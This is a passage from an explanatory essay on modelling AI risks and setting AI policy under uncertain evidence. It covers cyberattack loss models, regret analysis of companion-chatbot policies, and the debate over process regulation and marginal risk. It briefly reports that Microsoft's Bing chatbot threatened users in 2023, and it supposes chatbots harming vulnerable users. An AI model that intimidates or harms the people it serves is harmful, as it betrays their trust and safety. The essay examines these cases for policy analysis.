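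One proposed test is to check whether a predicted tenfold rise in damage appears in yearly figures. If it didn't, that would be a good reason to re-examine the model. But a tenfold rise would not confirm the model, since losses can grow for reasons unrelated to AI.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes further obstacles, based partly on a workshop with 22 experts. Sources disagree widely about the damage past attacks did. Databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI played a part. As more attackers use AI, researchers are losing the chance to observe attacks made without it.

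The estimates also go out of date quickly. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that new AI models have abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. That could help both attackers and the people who fix the vulnerabilities.

SaferAI's models don't include any new response by defenders. A reader commenting on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a SaferAI blog post about the models, objects that attacks should become much more frequent when they are profitable, and that companies losing money will improve their defences. He thinks these effects could change the result so much that it would be better to ask experts directly how much damage they expect.

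SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single total wouldn't show where the risk comes from or where to reduce it. Both points are reasonable, but knowing how a total was reached is of limited use if the total is wrong. The reader also points out that if experts agree on every step and still disagree about the total, they must disagree with the model that connects the steps. SaferAI hopes to try both methods and compare them.

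*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study published by the research organisation GovAI, comes closer to the reader's proposal. It surveyed experts about worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. The experts' median estimate of yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, when they assumed that AI systems with a certain hacking capability were widely available. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which policies would best reduce the risk.

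SaferAI also acknowledges in the comments that its models treat their parameters as independent, so making an attack more profitable in a model doesn't increase the number of attackers. Adding such links would mean asking experts for more estimates. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten parameters has 45. They think assuming independence is rarely justified, though it is common in current models.

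Risk models suit attacks better than diffuse harms, because an attack has a beginning, an end and a cost. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the job market. If a particular graduate failed to get a first job, nobody could list the steps that led to it, because many employers made small decisions for different reasons.

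### Scenarios

When people disagree about the steps themselves, they can describe several scenarios for how events might unfold. In one, a companion chatbot harms nobody, and lonely people just use it more. In another, it harms lonely people, and in a third, it harms all heavy users.

A scenario doesn't come with a probability unless someone estimates one. Three scenarios in a report aren't necessarily equally likely, and the middle one isn't necessarily the most likely. Adding events to a scenario can't make it more likely, though the detail may make it more convincing. If AI scams have a 50% chance of multiplying, banks then have a 20% chance of failing to respond, and customers then have a 10% chance of panicking, the whole sequence has a 1% chance, compared with 50% for the claim that scams will multiply.

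Scenarios are useful even without probabilities, because a government can check how a policy would perform in each one. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method for this called robust decision making. Analysts test each policy in many plausible models of the world, often thousands, and look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them. They then look for conditions in which a promising policy fails and try to improve the policy.

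They often use a measure called *regret*, which is the difference between the cost of a policy and the cost of the best available policy in the same scenario. The next table shows invented costs for three policies on companion chatbots, in millions of dollars a year, with regret in brackets. Costs include both the harm that remains and the benefits that users lose.

| Policy | Chatbot is harmless | It harms lonely people | It harms all heavy users | Largest regret |
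| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0 (0) | 60 (40) | 100 (50) | 50 |
| Safeguards for lonely users | 10 (10) | 20 (0) | 60 (10) | 10 |
| Strict time limits for everyone | 40 (40) | 45 (25) | 50 (0) | 40 |

Safeguards for lonely users are the best policy in only one of the three scenarios, but they are never more than $10 million worse than the best policy, whereas the other policies can be $40 million or $50 million worse. A government could therefore choose the safeguards without deciding which causal explanation is true.

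It might still be wrong to do so, because paying $10 million a year for safeguards is a waste if the chatbot is almost certainly harmless. If the two harmful scenarios are equally likely, making no change has the lower expected cost only when there is more than an 80% chance that the chatbot is harmless. People then only have to agree on whether the probability is above or below 80%, which is easier than agreeing on the probability itself.

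The result also depends on which scenarios the analysts include. Suppose safeguards might annoy users into switching to a more dangerous rival product. In that scenario, no change costs $30 million, safeguards cost $85 million and time limits cost $95 million. No change now looks safest because its largest regret is $50 million, while the largest regret for safeguards rises to $55 million. An analyst who had not considered the rival would have confidently recommended safeguards.

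A policy can also change as evidence arrives. The government could begin with safeguards for lonely users and agree in advance to add time limits if depression also rises among heavy users who aren't lonely. To tell the two harmful scenarios apart, it would need a comparison such as a trial or a staggered release.

### Acting before causal proof

Governments that act early on weak evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may occur before they are ready. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma".

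Several prominent people have argued for a high standard of evidence in AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. It also discusses an article in which Bommasani and 16 colleagues argue that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily.

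Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell think such standards can be self-defeating, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, in case the documents later appear in court. Effects on society are also harder to study than performance on a test, so researchers know less about them.

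A lack of past disasters can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. After nine safe flights, the base-rate formula for an event that has never happened still gives about a 5% chance of disaster on the next one.

Casper and colleagues also compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation. They object that the article by Bommasani and colleagues didn't disclose five authors' ties to industry. The article now includes a note that several authors have unlisted affiliations. Such ties are a good reason to examine an argument closely, but they don't make it wrong.

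Casper and colleagues' main proposal is to distinguish two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, such as by banning a product. *Process* regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, monitor products after release and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

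They list 15 measures of this kind and argue that the burden on companies would be light, partly because the largest developers have already promised to take some of them. This is convincing for registering a model, which is mostly paperwork, but independent risk assessments are likely to cost more. They also address the worry that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later, arguing that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers.

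The best argument on the other side concerns *marginal risk*, the risk that a technology adds to what people could already do without it. Marginal risk is a causal effect because it is defined relative to a counterfactual in which the technology isn't available. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) concluded that research on AI models that anyone can download was insufficient to establish their marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

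Ignoring the counterfactual can lead to policies with large drawbacks and little benefit. In the scam example, customers lose $21,000 with AI and would have lost $10,000 without it, so even a perfect ban on AI could save them only $11,000. If the government banned one company's model and the scammers switched to an equally good one, the ban would save nothing, and everyone who used the banned model for honest purposes would lose access to it.

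Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, add that nobody has the data to give meaningful probabilities for unprecedented AI disasters. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue for strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call resilience, instead of trying to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands.

The bank's payment delay halves losses whether a person or AI wrote the messages, so it saves $5,000 a year without AI and between $4,000 and $30,000 with AI, depending on AI's effect. If the delay costs less than $4,000 a year, the bank should introduce it without waiting to find out how AI affects losses.

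This works because every scam ends in a payment and customers who lose $500 can recover. Resilience helps much less when a harm is irreversible or nobody knows where to intervene. For example, a payment delay has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot that might be making some users psychotic.

The two sides agree more than the dispute suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also call for registration, monitoring and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that they don't say what regulators should do about this. The second Singapore Consensus, whose lead writers include Casper, made resilience a separate research priority because growing misuse showed that prevention was not enough.

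Different measures require different levels of evidence. If a measure costs C and would prevent harm worth H if the causal claim is true, it is worth taking when the claim's probability is above C / H. Suppose a warning on a chatbot costs $250,000 and would prevent $5 million of harm if the chatbot is dangerous. The warning is worth adding if the chance of danger is above 5%. A ban that costs users $15 million in lost benefits and would prevent $20 million of harm needs more than a 75% chance. Even above that level, it may be sensible to delay the ban if the harm is reversible and better evidence is coming.

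Most of the process rules proposed by Casper and colleagues prevent little harm directly. They are worth adopting mainly if the evidence they produce could change what a government does next. Many would produce documents about AI systems and their developers. These documents can show what a company knew and what its product did, but not what would have happened to users without the product.

Bengio and colleagues call for real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health, with a cautious and gradual release, as in trials of new medicines. If the developer assigned early access at random, the release would provide the missing comparison between people with and without access.
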